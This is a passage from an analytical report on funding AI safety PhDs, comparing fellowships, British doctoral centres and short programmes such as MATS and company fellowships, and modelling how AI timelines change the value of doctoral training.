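Fellows also agree to donate half their gross pay to charity, including half of any stock, if they take a job within two years at a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. The rule covers jobs on safety teams too, because the institute considers such a move "a net negative for humanity" if the company is racing to build very powerful AI and is not pushing for strong regulation.

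The postdoctoral version pays $80,000 a year for up to three years and includes a $10,000 research fund, according to the University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute* adds that applicants must find a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support their research.

The Future of Life Institute decided not to take autumn 2026 applications for either fellowship, or for its US–China AI governance fellowship, which pays PhD students on the same terms. The institute's *Fellowships* describes this as a pause to reassess the programme's direction and gives no date for reopening. The first Buterin PhD fellows were in the class of 2022, so the reassessment began before any class could have used all five years of support.

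The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate when their goals differ. In its first round, in 2024, it offered to top up PhD students' stipends to $40,000 a year, so a student with a $25,000 stipend would have received $15,000. Students propose their own research and can change it later, as long as they keep working on cooperative AI.

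The foundation has since become less generous with living costs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names 14 fellows from 240 applicants, who receive annual budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing. Only its "Scholars", from the top 1% of applicants (two or three people), also receive the living allowance, for up to three years. The other fellows need a stipend from another source, and one of them has an NSF fellowship. A fellow who lives on a research assistantship may still have to work on her PI's project, whatever she proposed to the foundation. The *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* is open until 20 December 2026 and again offers the three budgets.

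Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, supported AI students on more generous terms between 2018 and 2022. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) advertised up to five years of tuition, fees and a $40,000 stipend. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, fellows had a broad mandate to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable. The table combines the award records in that source with those in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* by Good Ventures, a foundation that funded much of Open Philanthropy's work.

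| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total award | Average per fellow | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | $1,135,000 | $162,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | – | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 | Open Philanthropy |

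The 2022 average is low partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows. If all eleven fellows cost the same, the two funders together spent about $216,000 per fellow. That is probably less than the cost of a full PhD, since some fellows were well into theirs. Adam Gleave, for instance, was already a fifth-year student at Berkeley.

### Doctoral centres in Britain

A British centre for doctoral training works much like an American training grant. UK Research and Innovation pays a university to select and train a group of students each year. The SAINTS centre at York describes itself as the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted entirely to AI safety. It plans to take 60 students for four years each, with the first group starting in September 2024, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*.

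Applicants do not need a supervisor or a research proposal. Academics read anonymised applications, then watch the shortlisted candidates in group discussions and interview them. Students choose a project with their supervisors only after they have an offer, and the project has to fit the team's research theme and the available data. They spend much of their first six months on courses and teamwork. Later they can work for a time at one of more than thirty partner organisations, which include companies, regulators and charities.

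The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* lists a tax-free stipend of £20,780 a year, fees and some conference costs, but no separate compute budget. SAINTS CDT's advertisement, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, offers a £31,000 stipend under a government pilot to students who qualify for domestic fees. Two students in the same year could therefore receive very different stipends for the same training.

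King's College London and Imperial College London run the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which has a narrower technical focus. It specialises in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules that people can inspect and sometimes prove correct. Its four-year PhD includes group projects with companies and training in the law and ethics of AI. The centre also admits "aligned" students, who take the training but get their funding elsewhere. Comparing them with the centre's own students would not show what the training adds, because both groups receive it.

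These centres define safety more broadly than the Buterin fellowship does. York's advertisement mentions careers in transport and health care, so a student who makes self-driving cars less likely to crash would fit in there but could not get a Buterin fellowship for that work alone.

| Programme | Closest type | Who picks the student | Who picks the project | Length | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
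| Buterin PhD | Fellowship | Future of Life Institute | Student, within existential safety | 5 years | From a $10,000 research fund |
| Buterin postdoc | Fellowship | Future of Life Institute | Postdoc, with a mentor's support | Up to 3 years | From a $10,000 research fund |
| Cooperative AI PhD | Fellowship, usually without a stipend | Cooperative AI Foundation | Student, within cooperative AI | Up to 3 years for Scholars | Annual budget |
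| Open Phil AI (2018–22) | Fellowship | Open Philanthropy | Student | Up to 5 years | From a research allowance |
| SAINTS, York | Training grant | Panel of academics | Student and supervisors, within the centre's themes | 4 years | No separate budget |

### Where the students work

The 17 Buterin PhD fellows, the 11 Open Philanthropy fellows of 2022 and the 14 Cooperative AI fellows of 2026 are 37 people in total, because five held both the Buterin and Open Philanthropy awards. The announcements give PhD universities for 32 of them. Ten were at Berkeley, five at Oxford and four at Stanford, and no other university had more than three. Berkeley may have the most because of its supervisors or because it is popular with strong applicants.

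The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, studies how to build AI that acts on human preferences even when it is unsure what they are. Cassidy Laidlaw, a 2022 Open Philanthropy fellow, worked on this problem under Russell and Anca Dragan. Three other 2022 fellows had been at CHAI before starting their PhDs. Erik Jenner stayed at Berkeley, Cynthia Chen went to ETH Zurich and Lauro Langosco went to Cambridge. CHAI therefore helped to train people who would not appear in a count of its PhD graduates. Some safety students at Berkeley are outside CHAI, including the two Cooperative AI fellows there, who are in statistics and cognitive science.

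At Cambridge, David Krueger supervised Langosco and Usman Anwar in 2022, but he has since moved to Montreal. At Oxford, Jakob Foerster supervises two of the 14 Cooperative AI fellows. One is trying to extract the implicit beliefs of AI agents, and the other is building environments where agents learn to negotiate and debate.

Stephen Casper, a Buterin fellow at MIT, joined the Algorithmic Alignment Group. Its head, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, did his PhD at Berkeley with Russell as one of three advisors. Casper has published on finding inputs that make language models misbehave. He also co-wrote a paper with Chen and Anwar, who were Buterin fellows at other universities, on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's judgements. The fellowship may have brought the three together, as its events are meant to do, but people in such a small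 field might have met anyway.

Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, is the clearest case of a fellow who became a PI. Jin received a Buterin fellowship in 2022 as a PhD student in Germany and Switzerland. The Future of Life Institute credits Jin's Jinesis AI Lab with 11 AI safety papers, seven of them at major machine learning or language conferences. Their topics include how retraining a model can weaken its safeguards and whether models that reason at length contribute less to a shared pot of money. Jin is first author only on the oldest paper, from 2022. Other people are first authors on the remaining ten, as one would expect once a researcher starts supervising others.

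Those 11 papers are among the 15 that the institute lists as results of the whole PhD programme. The list is clearly a selection, so it can't show how groups compare or how many papers a fellow writes. The fellowship lists also don't show how large these groups are, because they leave out students funded by assistantships or other awards.

### Short programmes that recruit the same people

Anthropic began its fellowship as a pilot, planning to take 10 to 15 people for six months. The programme now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Anthropic provides about $15,000 of computing a month. Its researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. Applicants don't need a PhD, publications or experience in machine learning.

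OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work with a mentor and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, but they get no access to OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). They receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. The total is roughly $150,000 per person, although the credits cost OpenAI less than their list price. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's average award for several years of a PhD was about $215,000.

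MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, finds mentors at universities, companies and other non-profits. Applicants choose which mentors they want to work with, and those on the empirical track first take tests of coding and research judgement. Applicants and mentors rank each other before MATS makes offers. For early 2027, MATS is offering 12 weeks at $6,400 a month, with housing and meals. MATS says over 80% of fellows get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In 2026 it added a residency of up to two years, as long as many postdocs.

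| Programme | Length | Pay | Compute | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Stipend set in each call | About $15,000 a month | Over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | First group still at work |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security |

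Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the similar Astra Fellowship, which pays $8,400 and provides about $15,000 of computing each month. An OpenAI fellow earns more in eleven weeks than a Buterin PhD fellow receives in a year. The computing that a fellow at OpenAI or Anthropic gets in one month is worth more than the Buterin fellow's $10,000 research fund. A PhD student who needs to train or test large models may find the computing harder to turn down than the pay.

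In all these short programmes, as in research assistantships, a mentor usually has a lot of influence over the project. But the programmes are much shorter than assistantships, so the mentor has a strong reason to suggest a project that will work quickly, as a PI does when a student is about to leave. Extensions weaken that reason, and a company that hopes to hire its fellows has a further reason to teach them.

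The programmes also send people into PhDs. Two of the 2026 Cooperative AI fellows were at MATS when the foundation chose them, and a third, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, had taken part in it twice. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 22% of the researchers on an extension of the spring 2024 programme were pursuing a PhD five months after finishing, and another 17% had not found employment.

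### Who stays in safety work

Two sources give similar figures for how many people stay in AI safety after short programmes. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 have stayed in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, gives a figure of about 80%, based on 647 profiles from nine programmes, including MATS. Clay calls this a rough indication because it relied on AI tools and a quick personal judgement of what counts as AI safety. Some of the 647 people were still in their programme.

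Clay's sample also included only people who mentioned the programme on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If the 647 were two-thirds of all participants and only half of the others stayed, the share for the whole group would be 70%, not 80%. People can also stay by moving from one programme to the next. Clay found that 11% went on to another fellowship, although only 7% did so after MATS.

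The figures depend heavily on which jobs count. Anthropic reports a fellow joining its safety staff as a success, but the Future of Life Institute would generally count the same move by a Buterin fellow as harmful. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of alumni worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, identified three alumni working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). Another respondent was a postdoc in a different subject who thought about alignment in their spare time.

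In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni about how the programme had helped them, the most common answer was greater research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Greater skill adds to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV, like a fellowship's prestige, may only change who gets a job. The respondents volunteered, and satisfied alumni were probably more likely to reply.

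### Records that would settle more

None of these figures shows what participants would have done without the programme. Applicants already want to work on AI safety, and the programmes choose the most promising, so many might have entered the field anyway. Comparing participants with rejected applicants, of whom there are many, would reduce this selection effect. According to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS records, the programme had 2,210 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026.

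In that round, MATS scored applicants and sent about 600 on to the final stage, which creates a cut-off that a regression discontinuity could use. The design would be weak, because applicants just above the cut-off had only a small chance of a place. If one in ten of them got in, and the programme raised a participant's chance of staying in safety work by 20 percentage points, applicants just above the cut-off would be only two points more likely to stay than those just below it. Comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first on the waiting list would be more informative.

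The PhD fellowships, by contrast, have too few fellows. Open Philanthropy made 29 awards in the four years for which it or Good Ventures gives the number of applicants. If 80% of those fellows and 60% of 29 applicants who narrowly missed an award still worked on AI safety, even a gap that large could easily be due to chance. Several funders would have to pool their records to measure a realistic effect.

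Research quality is even harder to judge. MATS reports more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations across over 630 people, but a few popular papers could account for most of the citations. Anthropic's figure of 65% includes every fellow who published work from the fellowship, whatever its quality. Neither record follows individuals long enough to show whether they later chose better problems, which is where autonomy and exploration seemed to matter for Japanese life scientists.

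Some of the missing data on PhDs will become available as students finish. The York centre's first full-time students are due to finish in 2028, and the 2022 Buterin fellows complete their five years in 2027. Most of Open Philanthropy's fellows from 2018 to 2020 should have finished by now, so a funder could already look up where they work, what they have published since and whether they supervise students.

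## What the evidence implies for AI safety PhD funding

A funder making grants this winter has to decide before it can know how the first Buterin fellows' careers turn out. It can still write down its beliefs about a student's future and work out which of them its decision depends on.

### A simple value model

Let *a* be a student's yearly research output during the PhD, *b* her yearly output afterwards, *q* the chance that she stays in AI safety, and *p*(*t*) the probability that human research still matters in year *t*. The expected value of her research is

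*V* = *a* × (sum of *p*(*t*) over the PhD) + *q* × *b* × (sum of *p*(*t*) over the later career)

Suppose an established researcher produces one unit of research a year. A PhD student produces 0.4 units a year for five years, then has a 50% chance of staying and producing 1 unit a year for another fifteen. These numbers and the others used in the model below are invented. If human research matters throughout, the PhD yields 2 units and the later career an expected 7.5, which is 79% of the total. If the probability that it matters starts at 1 and falls by 30% each year, the later career accounts for 20% of a much smaller total.

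| Yearly fall in the probability | Value of PhD research | Value of later research | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 7.50 | 79% |
| 5% | 1.81 | 4.15 | 70% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 2.34 | 59% |
| 30% | 1.11 | 0.28 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.03 | 4% |

The two parts are equal when the fall is about 14% a year. Human research could stop mattering because AI does all of it better, because companies and governments have already made the decisions it was meant to inform, or because a catastrophe has happened.

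The yearly fall matters more than any other input, since raising it from zero to 30% removes 85% of the value. It also determines which other inputs are worth debating.

| Change to one input | Effect on *V*, no fall | Effect on *V*, 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Student output rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | +11% | +40% |
| Chance of staying rises from 50% to 75% | +39% | +10% |
| Later career lasts 25 years instead of 15 | +53% | Under +1% |
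| Student output climbs from 0 to 0.8 over the PhD, with the same total | None | −27% |

So far the model has included the value of everything the student does, but the funder should count only what its money changes. Suppose that without the grant she would do a PhD on another topic and still have a 30% chance of moving into AI safety afterwards. If human research matters throughout, the grant then adds 5.0 units instead of 9.5. The correction is much smaller with the 30% fall, from 1.39 units to 1.22, because most of the value then comes from the PhD itself.

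### How long human research will matter

Some forecasts imply a fall even steeper than 30%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

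Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration in November 2026 below 4%. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Much of this evidence concerns a single company, and some of it is people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic.

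These forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A funder that changed its plans with every quarterly update would change them twenty times during a five-year PhD.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Over two years, those figures imply that the chance that such AI has not yet arrived falls by about 30% and 10% a year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which implies a fall closer to 5% a year. The two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely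 different, but the difference is large for a PhD funder, because the later career accounts for a fifth of the value under Kokotajlo's forecast and well over half under Erdil's.

This conversion assumes that human research stops mattering once AI passes the experts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to doubt that. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In the first results of their own tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers written by leading agents. They plan to repeat the tests with better models.

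Julian Togelius, who is hiring PhD students and postdocs for a new lab that studies AI for games and creativity, describes the agents more favourably. In *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius 2026), he says that a single prompt now typically produces a solid but boring paper that would once have been a respectable first publication for a student. Both accounts may be accurate. Agents would then have taken over much of what a student does in her first years while leaving open-ended research to people. In the model, that lowers *a* and does not change *b*. If the student's own contribution drops to 0.2 units a year and the probability falls by 10% a year, later work accounts for 74% of the value instead of 59%.

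### A hedge against being wrong

In June 2026, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, gave a talk at Stanford about planning a career when artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be close. 新浪科技's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026) reports that he began with a conversation he had with a graduate student who was sure AGI would arrive within three years but, a few minutes later, was planning to finish the PhD, do a postdoc and find a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein found this puzzling. He warned against spending two years on a problem only to see someone get a better result by asking the newest model. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports that he also advised choosing topics that benefit from growing computing power and not treating the academic path as the safe option. He did not say outright whether young people should do a PhD.

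The student's plan may have been more sensible than it sounded. If the chance that human research still matters falls by 30% each year, it is below 3% by the eleventh year. That is a much stronger claim than that AI will probably overtake researchers soon. If a funder instead gives an 80% chance to the 30% fall and a 20% chance to a slow case in which human research matters for all twenty years, later work makes up 57% of the expected value, because the slow case includes so much more research. Later work makes up at least half of the expected value if the slow case has a probability above about 13%.

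This arithmetic is the case for funding PhDs as a hedge. Isola (2026) makes a similar case to students in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, arguing that what experts expect in *N* years may take 10*N*, and that a student can change direction when the frontier does. Isola, who runs a laboratory at MIT, also thinks that becoming an expert will take nearly as many hours as before, and that society will want people who understand each piece of the puzzle even if AI is smarter than they are. The last claim seems more plausible in AI safety than in most fields, since somebody has to judge whether an AI's research on its own safety deserves trust.

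There are two good objections to the hedge. One is that a unit of research may be worth more if time is short, because few other people will get to work on the problem. If research is worth five times as much in the fast case, later work's share of the expected value falls from 57% to 35%. The other, from *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, is that very short timelines probably mean something like today's best systems will scale up to AGI, and academics have more trouble working on those systems than company researchers do. The essay still treats a person's fit for a PhD as especially important, and a funder can judge fit better than it can predict timelines.

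The other objection is that the funder could wait and fund students in 2029 if progress slows. But by then good advisors may have left for companies, and a student who starts in 2029 will finish around 2034. The hedge is therefore a better argument for keeping good groups going than for expanding them as fast as possible. The field's own programmes already favour short training over PhDs. Hundreds of people have been through MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, whereas the dedicated PhD fellowships have supported dozens. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* links the field's separate system of training and publishing partly to researchers who think they have no time to write papers.

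### Fellowships or grants to groups

NSF fellows' advantage in publications appeared only after graduate school. This finding should apply fairly well to AI safety, because NSF's programme includes computer science. A fellowship that raises later output by 10% raises *V* by 8% if the probability does not fall, but by only 2% if it falls by 30%. A group grant that raises output during the PhD by 10% raises *V* by 2% in the first case and 8% in the second.

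Neither figure includes computing, and the NSF comparison provides no evidence about it. A grant to a group can pay for processors that several students share, and the PI can reassign them when a student leaves. A fellow with a $10,000 research fund may have to choose a smaller question or depend on the PI anyway. A sensible combination would be a portable stipend for the student and computing money for the group.

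A funder should also ask how the PI will spend the stipend money that the fellowship saves. The grant supports more than one career if the PI hires another safety student, but a funder with the Future of Life Institute's aims may gain very little if the money goes to a student who works on making AI more capable.

### New students or students already enrolled

Students' output probably rises during the PhD. Suppose a student produces 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 units of research in years one to five. Funding her last two years then supports 4.5 units per year of funding, including research from her later career, compared with 1.9 for funding a new student for all five years. If the value of research falls by 30% a year, the figures are 0.99 and 0.20.

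The comparison overstates the value of funding the enrolled student, because she would probably finish whoever paid. The funder gains only if the money moves her from another topic to AI safety, or gives her computing power or time she would otherwise lack. Funding a new student is better if the money is more than 2.3 times as likely to make the difference for the new student as for the enrolled one. With the 30% fall, it has to be more than 4.9 times as likely.

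A new student may also displace another, as happened in American mathematics, or add to the total, as in the economics departments with spare advising capacity. Computing today may be closer to economics, because a lack of money caused most of the recent cuts in admissions, and a stipend solves that problem. A stipend would not help where safety advisors have no time for another student.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that new students who apply in autumn also wait almost a year to start. The model counts from the first day of the PhD, so if value falls by 30% a year, that wait reduces the total by another 30%. A funder who expects short timelines should look first for second- and third-year students who want to change topic, and offer them enough funding to do so.

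### A few strong advisors or many

The economics results support choosing active researchers as advisors and letting them take more students. But a machine learning advisor may have to obtain processors, keep shared code working and read results every week, which is more like running a laboratory than advising economics students.

Larger groups carry a risk because their trainees were less likely to train others. In physics in 1990, the survival rates were 61% for trainees from small groups and 33% for those from large ones. If these were the chances of staying in AI safety, putting a student in a large group would lower *V* by 38% if the probability did not fall, and by 11% if it fell by 30%. Both reductions are probably overestimates, since many safety researchers have useful careers without supervising a student.

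Students of early-career advisors did better, which is a reason to consider funding new PIs. New PIs are easy to find in AI safety because the field is young, but their records are short. Even in economics, advisors' records predicted students' careers poorly, so backing two or three famous names is risky. A funder could instead spread the same money over eight or ten active researchers and limit how many funded students each may take. This sacrifices little if the advisors are about equally good, and it protects the funder if one of them leaves for a company.

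### Assigned or self-chosen projects

Japanese life science students with more autonomy did worse at first and better later. Suppose autonomy lowers a student's output during the PhD from 0.4 to 0.3 units a year. If her probability of going on to do research doesn't fall, a 7% rise in her later output would make up for the loss. If that probability falls by 30%, her later output would have to double.

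The initial loss is probably smaller in machine learning, especially now that agents can run the first tests. Togelius expects technical PhDs to become more like art school, with supervisors spending less time on technique and more on each student's taste in questions. But Togelius also warns of "understanding debt", which builds up when agents have done so much of a project that the researcher can no longer direct it well. A student who has never implemented anything may build up this debt as easily on a project she chose herself as on one her PI assigned.

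新浪科技 reports that slow, open-ended exploration is Sohl-Dickstein's favourite way of doing science, but that he thinks it may not keep up with AI. When an audience member asked whether research taste has to come from long exploration, he suggested that tools might make the exploration more efficient.

A PI could reasonably assign a short first project and let the student choose the second. The student would get early supervision and a result, and the PI would lose a few months at most if the student's own idea failed. A funder can help by not asking for a five-year plan.

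### PhD students, postdocs and research engineers

A Buterin postdoc receives a stipend of $240,000 over three years, and a PhD fellow receives $200,000 over five years plus tuition and fees, so the two cost about the same. Suppose the postdoc produces 0.8 units a year and would otherwise have worked on something else. She is already trained, and the post raises her chance of staying in AI safety for the next fifteen years only from 40% to 50%. If the probability does not fall, funding her adds 3.9 units, compared with 5.0 for a PhD student whom the grant drew into the field. If it falls by 30% a year, the postdoc adds 1.87 units and the student adds 1.22. The postdoc adds more than the student once the annual fall exceeds about 8%.

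That threshold is low enough for a funder with fairly ordinary views about AI to prefer postdocs, if it can find good ones. Good candidates may be scarce because so many computing graduates go straight to industry. But a safety postdoc does work that AI companies want, so she may avoid the lasting loss of earnings that biomedical postdocs suffer.

For people without a doctorate, the choice is often between a PhD and an engineering job. Adam Gleave's essay *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives to a PhD are usually much worse at training research leads, but it advises people who want to become strong empirical contributors to start as engineers on a great team. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that a doctorate takes three to seven years and that machine learning employers care about good work, not degrees. It also says that people in companies and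 non-profits typically see more of their managers than students see of their supervisors, though it adds that a great mentor matters most. The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because one is about leading research and the other is partly about getting a job.

An academic group might hire an engineer to run large experiments and maintain code that every student uses. The link between technicians and top-journal papers at MIT is weak evidence in favor of this. AI agents now write much of the code that such an engineer would have written in 2024, so the case for hiring one depends increasingly on whether the group's experiments are large or awkward enough to need constant attention.

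### When AI companies hire the graduates

Academia also trains people for the companies that build the most advanced AI. National figures don't separate those companies from other technology firms, so they can't show how many safety PhDs work at them. Some funders would regard such a job as the point of the training, and others as a loss.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose work helped found modern AI, addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*,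 likewise says that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

To put this disagreement into the model, suppose half of those who stay in AI safety join companies. With no fall in the probability, *V* is still 9.5 if their work there is as useful as work elsewhere, and 5.75 if it is useless. If it does as much harm as the others do good, the two halves cancel and only the 2 units from the PhD remain. With a 30% fall, the corresponding values are 1.39, 1.25 and 1.11, so a funder who expects very short timelines has less reason to worry about where its graduates go. It should worry more about students who leave for a company in their second year.

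No study has measured the effect of one more safety researcher inside a company. The effect must vary with the job, because testing whether a model is safe to release has a different influence from making it follow instructions more reliably. Graduates may also change employers. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, which will presumably benefit from what he learned at Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a move in the other direction, from a funder to a team that shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

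By Becker's reasoning, a company may pay for a four-month fellowship if many fellows then join it, but it has little reason to fund five years of general training for someone who may leave for a rival, a regulator or a university. A charity that pays for a PhD adds more if the student goes on to work somewhere that could not have paid for the training.

Whether she can do so depends on what jobs exist. Since only about one computing PhD in eight could become a professor, most of the others will need an employer outside the universities. One such employer is LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. A funder that agrees with Bengio about the companies should therefore pay for research posts at places like LawZero as well as for PhDs. Otherwise, many of its graduates will work for the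 companies it hoped they would avoid.
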